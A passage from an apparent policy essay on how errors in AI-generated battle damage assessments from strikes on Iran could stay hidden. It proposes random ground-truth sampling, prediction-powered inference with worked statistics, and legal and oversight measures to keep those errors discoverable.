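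As with the launchers, some of the dispute came from measuring different things. The CIA director said that rebuilding would take years. Just Security's *Intelligence Implications of the Shifting Iran Strike Narrative* points out that this could be true even if the programme had lost only months, because Iran would not need all three sites to make a weapon. Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that the centrifuges at Fordow were "no longer operational", which could be true even if they were intact.

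Nobody outside Iran could establish where the uranium was. Before the strikes Iran had 408.6 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent. The IAEA counts about 42 kilograms as enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had nearly enough for ten. Satellites had photographed trucks at Fordow on 19 June, three days before the attack. The company that took the pictures, now called Vantor, believed that some of the trucks were carrying earth to seal the tunnels. Other experts thought that trucks might also have removed the uranium, which would fit the photographs equally well.

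Later images supported the view that the damage was heavy. CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program* found extensive damage at all three sites. Five months after the strikes, the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that studies nuclear programmes, judged the three main sites largely destroyed, with little significant activity since. The institute could not determine what had happened inside the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had worked to regain access to at least one entrance.

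Inspectors could have answered the question by going in, but Iran was still keeping them out in November 2026. The image restrictions also made it harder to watch from above. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026), which summarises a New York Times video, lists monitoring of Iran's nuclear programme among the work the restrictions hindered. Of all the assessments in these two conflicts, the ones about the tunnels come closest to fitting the strong claim. They are hard to check because of rock, rubble and Iran's refusal to admit inspectors, and would have been just as hard to check if no AI had been involved.

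### Does reality expose errors anyway?

An enemy that keeps launching missiles cannot have lost them all. This is a serious problem for the strong claim, because someone could reply that the enemy's behaviour reveals the truth and that none of these checks is essential. A software error cannot stop the enemy from launching a surviving missile, and the launch reveals the missile without any official's approval. Three weeks after Trump said that Iran had nothing left in a military sense, Israel, the Gulf states and American troops were still under regular attack. In June, more than a month into a ceasefire, Iran brought down an American helicopter and attacked US forces in Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan.

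But a launch is evidence only of the minimum number of launchers that survive. For example, strikes on 100 launchers might have destroyed 50 according to one assessment and 90 according to another. If Iran then fires ten missiles a day, either assessment could be right, because ten launchers are enough to do that. The attacks rule out only a claim that fewer than ten launchers survive, and not even that if one launcher can fire several times a day. Events can therefore refute a claim that all or nearly all the launchers were destroyed, but they can't settle whether it was half or nine tenths, which planners most need to know.

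A lack of launches is even weaker evidence of how much was destroyed, because launchers that stay in their tunnels during a ceasefire look the same as destroyed ones. If the enemy is saving its weapons, the attacker may not discover that it overestimated the damage until those weapons are used against it. Similarly, if Iran does not build a nuclear weapon in the next few years, the reason could be severe damage, or slight damage and a decision to wait.

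The opposite mistake, recording a destroyed launcher as intact, is also hard to detect from later events. No missile launch will reveal the error, and the result is a second strike on a wreck. In this war the United States fired about 1,100 long-range stealth cruise missiles and more than 1,000 Tomahawks, roughly ten times as many Tomahawks as the Pentagon buys in a year. Nobody has published an estimate of how many of these missiles hit something that was already destroyed.

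The number of missiles Iran launched also doesn't show how many civilians were killed. The Human Rights Activists News Agency, a US-based group, has counted more than 1,700 civilians killed in Iran, while Admiral Brad Cooper, who oversaw the war, has disputed suggestions that thousands died. To check the count, investigators need names, witnesses and access to the places where people died.

The enemy sometimes supplies such evidence, but it chooses what to release. Iran released the video from Minab and the pictures of damaged American bases because they served its cause. It had good reason to hide its surviving launchers and the condition of its tunnels. Errors that embarrass the attacker and help the defender are therefore more likely to become public than errors neither side wants to expose, so the number of known errors is a poor guide to the total.

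Even when a launch exposes an error, it rarely shows what the error was. Suppose Maven had marked 40 launchers in one valley as destroyed, and a missile was then launched from there. At least one of the 40 assessments might be wrong, or the missile might have come from a launcher nobody had found. To correct the software, a developer would need to know which image it had misclassified and whether it had misclassified others in the same way. Someone would have to examine the strikes one by one to find out.

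## Keeping errors discoverable with a small random sample

Observers could not inspect all of the roughly 13,000 targets that American forces struck in Iran. But if the sites were chosen at random, a few hundred visits would be enough to estimate how often the assessments were wrong. In a random sample, every case has a known probability of selection, so errors should turn up among the visited sites about as often as among the rest.

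The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of visits and hardly at all on the number of strikes. Four hundred visits give almost as precise an estimate for 100,000 targets as for 10,000, so a small team of observers can check software that produces thousands of assessments.

### How 400 visits correct 10,000 assessments

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a way to combine many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. For an average, the rule is:

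corrected average = AI's average over all cases − AI's average error on the sample

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI system assesses 10,000 targets and calls 80 per cent of them destroyed. Observers visit 400 targets chosen at random and find the following:

| AI's verdict | Really destroyed | Really not destroyed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | 272 | 48 | 320 |
| Not destroyed | 8 | 72 | 80 |
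| Total | 280 | 120 | 400 |

In the sample, the AI wrongly labelled 48 targets (12 per cent) as destroyed and eight (2 per cent) as not destroyed. These errors partly cancel out, so it overstated the share of targets destroyed by 10 percentage points. The corrected figure for all 10,000 targets is 80 − 10, or 70 per cent.

The 95 per cent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(V(error)/*n* + V(AI)/*N*)

V(error) is the variance of the AI's errors, V(AI) is the variance of its verdicts, *n* is the number of visits and *N* the number of targets. If each verdict counts as 1 for "destroyed" and 0 for "not destroyed", V(error) is 0.13 and V(AI) is 0.16. The margin is 3.6 points, nearly all of it from the first term. The visits alone would also give 70 per cent, but with a margin of 4.5 points. Observers would need about 616 visits to reach 3.6 points without the AI, so its assessments save roughly 216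 visits.

The saving depends on the AI's accuracy. If the AI were wrong in only 4 per cent of cases, the margin could fall to about 2 points. If it were wrong in 25 per cent, with equal numbers of errors each way, the margin would be 5 points, which is wider than if the AI were ignored. *PPI++* (2023) describes a version of the method that avoids this by giving the predictions less weight when they are poor.

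The corrected figure does not depend on trusting the AI. In *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, Reagan Mozer (2026), a statistician at Bentley University, traces this property to survey research of the 1970s. Mozer shows that the rule for averages is identical to one survey statisticians already used, and that it is valid because the sample is chosen at random. Survey statisticians also treat the 10,000 targets as a fixed list that the AI has assessed in full. The average of the AI's assessments then has no sampling error, and the margin shrinks slightly to 3.5 points.

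The sample corrects the total but not most of the individual verdicts. Forty-eight false kills among 400 visits imply about 1,200 among all 10,000 targets, and nobody would know which targets were the other 1,150 or so. A commander would still know that about 15 per cent of the "destroyed" verdicts were false, and developers could examine the 48 for a common cause. Analysts who rechecked only the "not destroyed" verdicts, the practice that creates verification bias, would have found the eight errors among those verdicts and none of the 48 false kills.

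A single correction can also mislead anyone who compares groups. Suppose 7,500 of the targets are on the surface and 2,500 underground, and the AI calls 80 per cent of each group destroyed. It overstates the destruction by 2 points on the surface and by 34 points underground, an average of 10 points across all targets. Applying the average correction to both groups gives 70 per cent for each, but the true figures are 78 and 46. Mozer shows that more visits do not reduce this kind of bias. The remedy is to calculate the error separately for each group, for example by visiting 200 sites of each kind and weighting the results by group size when combining them.

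### The conditions for a valid sample

The sample has to come from a complete list of strikes, because a site missing from the list can never be selected. The Pentagon can evidently compile such lists for some operations. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said in a sworn declaration in June that Grok had contributed to Maven workflows used to strike "2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". A list of strikes still leaves out any launcher that the software never detected. To count those, observers would have to search randomly chosen squares of land.

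Someone outside the command that carried out the strikes should draw the sample, and only after the command has recorded its verdicts. Otherwise the command could leave out doubtful sites or take more care over the ones it knew would be checked. The Pentagon's inspector general has some experience with this, having drawn a random sample of 140 intelligence products in the Central Command investigation.

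The observers should not know what the AI concluded. A burnt-out shell beside a crater can be hard to interpret, and an observer who has already read "destroyed" may be swayed towards that answer. If observers deferred to the AI on 16 of its 48 false kills, they would measure an average error of 6 points instead of 10, and the corrected figure would be 74 per cent. The margin would also shrink to 3.1 points, so the interval would look more precise but exclude the true value of 70 per cent.

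Observers also have to arrive before anyone moves the evidence. In Kosovo, the argument over removed wrecks was never settled because the survey team came weeks after the strikes. If the enemy had towed away a fifth of the destroyed vehicles in the example, and observers recorded every empty site as a miss, the corrected figure would fall to 56 per cent. Observers should therefore be able to record "cannot tell", and should note how long after the strike they arrived.

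Developers will want to train the next model on the visited sites, since their labels are the most reliable available. But a model usually does better on cases it has already seen, so its errors on those 400 sites would understate its errors elsewhere. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the model has not been trained on the sample. Mozer points to a later version of their method that splits the sample, so that each case is used to correct only a model that was not trained on it.

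Visiting 40 places with ten targets each would be cheaper than visiting 400 scattered sites, but an AI system's errors probably cluster by place, much as the building-damage models went wrong wherever a building differed from its neighbours. The formula for a panel of similar models applies here too. If errors at the same place have a correlation of 0.2, the 400 clustered visits give only as much information as about 143 scattered ones, and the margin of error grows from 3.6 to about 6 points.

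*Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations* (2026) examines a related question for maps made from satellite data, where nearby places tend to be alike. Survey statisticians treat the true state of every place as fixed and only the choice of sample as random. Under that approach, similarity between neighbouring places does not invalidate the estimate, but the margin of error has to reflect how the sites were sampled.

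### Other ways to preserve independent evidence

Ground visits will always be rare, so other measures have to protect the evidence for the remaining strikes. The most basic is to keep the raw sensor data unaltered. A computer can calculate a short code from an image file, and the code changes if anyone alters a single pixel. If the command sent these codes to the inspector general soon after each strike, an investigator could confirm years later that a file was the original, without the inspector general having to store the images. Better software could then reanalyse the images, though a convincing decoy would still look real.

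Planted errors test the people who review the AI's work. Suppose staff slip 50 deliberately wrong verdicts into the analysts' queue and the analysts correct 20, which suggests they catch about 40 per cent of errors. If they also corrected 200 of the AI's own errors in the same period, the AI probably made about 500, and about 300 remain. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are easier to spot, more than 300 remain. Staff must withdraw every planted verdict before a commander acts on it.

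A third measure is to send a random share of the raw images to analysts who work without the AI. Just Security reports that in early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Today's models may do much better, but the military can only make such a comparison while it has analysts who can do the job unaided. These analysts can misread images too, but their disagreements with the AI could show where to send observers.

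The WARP Act, a bill from Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, addresses the loss of such skills. It would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects its personnel's performance and under what conditions it improves or degrades their abilities.

Independent checkers also need a legal right to see the records, and American law already provides one route. Government Executive's *Inspector general group announces pick to lead oversight of Iran war* (2026) explains that the council of federal inspectors general must designate one of its members to oversee any overseas contingency operation that lasts more than 60 days. Senator Tammy Duckworth pressed the council to do so for Iran. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon inspector general leading comprehensive government-wide oversight of Iran war* (2026), the council appointed Platte Moring, the Pentagon's inspector general, on 12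 May. Moring's office is outside Central Command but inside the department, and the president can remove him. His authority also covers only the government's own files, so he cannot inspect a tunnel in Iran.

### Danger, cost, access and secrecy

The most obvious objection is that observers could die. An expert quoted in The Washington Times (2026) accepted that damage assessment from the air has limits, but said putting people on the ground in a war zone like Iran was "very, very dangerous". The Intercept (2026) reported that in May the American commander of the war said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools.

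People have carried out surveys in countries at war. During the Vietnam War, Vietnamese interviewers questioned people in randomly chosen hamlets every month. Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears mines, has nearly 400 operational staff in Ukraine, and its survey teams covered more than 1.1 billion square metres there between 2022 and 2025, using drones extensively. Both efforts had the consent of a government that controlled much of the territory, but an American team in Iran would not have such consent.

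When people cannot visit a site, a low-flying drone or a local witness may be the best substitute. Drone footage cannot show the inside of most buildings, so a check that relies on it would probably repeat some of the AI's mistakes and make the AI look more accurate than it is. Witnesses can report what was inside, but they may fear the authorities or favor one side in the war.

Cost is a weaker objection than it first appears. The team in Kosovo visited 429 locations with about 30 people, more than the example requires. Even 100 visits would give a margin of error of about 7 points, enough to show that a claim of 80 per cent was too high if the true figure was 70. Small samples are much worse at finding rare faults. If a fault affected one strike in 200, 100 visits would have a 61 per cent chance of missing it, and 400 visits a 13 per cent chance. Choosing convenient sites to save money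 would do more harm than visiting fewer sites, because the results would then describe only places near good roads, like the six that Haun revisited.

Observers will be unable to reach some sites, and no formula can supply the missing results. Suppose observers in the example could visit only 300 of the 400 sites and found 210 targets destroyed, which is again 70 per cent. The other 100 targets could all be destroyed or all be intact, so the true share for the sample could lie between 52.5 and 77.5 per cent, before allowing for sampling error. If only 20 sites were out of reach and 70 per cent of the visited targets were destroyed, the range would be 66.5 to 71.5 per cent.

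Replacing each unreachable site with the nearest accessible one would hide the uncertainty about the unreachable sites. The hardest places to enter, such as tunnels, are often the hardest to judge from above, so the replacements would probably make the AI look more accurate than it is. It would be more honest to publish a corrected figure for the accessible sites and state that the figure for the others has not been checked.

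The military could also object that publishing the results would help the enemy, but the overall correction would reveal little, and details such as which decoys fooled the AI could go only to the inspector general and the committees of Congress that handle classified material. A department that decides what to publish after seeing the results may release the flattering ones and hold back the others, as Hegseth's advisers reportedly held back the Minab findings until after an election. Agreeing on a publication date before drawing the sample would reduce that bias. Outsiders cannot count on producing the missing results themselves, because satellite companies can restrict access to their images, as Planet did.

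### Laws, proposals and trials in 2025 and 2026

Recent legislation would preserve some of the records needed to check assessments, but it does much less to produce independent evidence. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets US military policy. Many speed up adoption, while others require standards and frameworks for the Pentagon's use of AI. Section 6602 requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track and evaluate the performance of their AI. Tech Policy Press calls this framework "threadbare" compared with the Biden administration's 2024 guidance, which provided for evaluation by an independent reviewing authority.

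The bills for fiscal 2027 go further on records. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the Senate committee's version, which would require autonomous weapons and military AI systems to keep records of target selection data and logic. It would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such a repository would help fix known faults, but it would contain only the failures that somebody noticed, so it would be subject to verification bias too. The bill would require the Pentagon's weapons-testing office to confirm that the systems work in realistic conditions, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

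Two Senate bills describe the records in more detail. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* calls for records of targeting data, decision logic and operators' actions detailed enough for a review after an engagement. That review would test whether the force had complied with the rules, not whether it had destroyed the target. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would require logs sufficient for "oversight, investigation, and after-action review". It covers AI that fuses intelligence or recommends targets for lethal operations, so it might also cover damage assessments that lead to a second strike.

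Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that analyses intelligence and ranks options for commanders, which describes much of what Maven does. The House version of the 2027 act would order an update that covers these systems and requires them to be auditable and traceable.

None of this was yet law in mid-October. The full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had cleared only committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Just Security expected the final act to include some of the AI safeguards, but noted that none of the Senate bills it compared deals with post-strike reviews or investigations of civilian harm to which AI contributed. None of the provisions it describes requires observers to visit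 a random sample of strikes, though the Pentagon may run such checks in secret.

Researchers outside the military have tested damage-detection software on a large scale. *Open Access Battle Damage Detection* (2024) checked a method based on satellite radar against 633,199 hand-labelled building footprints in 12 cities in Ukraine, Palestine, Syria and Iraq. Given one damaged and one undamaged building, the method gave the damaged one the higher score about 88 per cent of the time in eight Ukrainian cities and 81 per cent in Gaza. These results measure agreement with the people who labelled the buildings, and any labels made from overhead images could miss the same damage that the software misses. A project at Carnegie Mellon University comes closer to a ground check by comparing drone data on damage from Hurricane Ian with assessments by the US disaster agency, FEMA.

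The inspector general has also started two evaluations that touch on military assessments. The first, opened in May, examines whether Southern Command, which has been attacking suspected drug boats, followed the military's six-phase targeting cycle. The last phase is assessment, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon inspector general to review US strikes on suspected drug boats*. Staff could have followed the cycle and still reached the wrong verdict. The second, announced in June, is the *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), addressed to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency among others.

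The review of the Iran war is the best opportunity for a random sample. In early June, Moring and the acting inspector general of the State Department were still drawing up their oversight plan. They could ask Central Command for a full list of strikes, draw 400 at random, and have analysts who had not seen the original verdicts assess the raw images. This could be done without sending anyone to Iran, but it would not detect a good decoy or reveal what had happened inside a tunnel.
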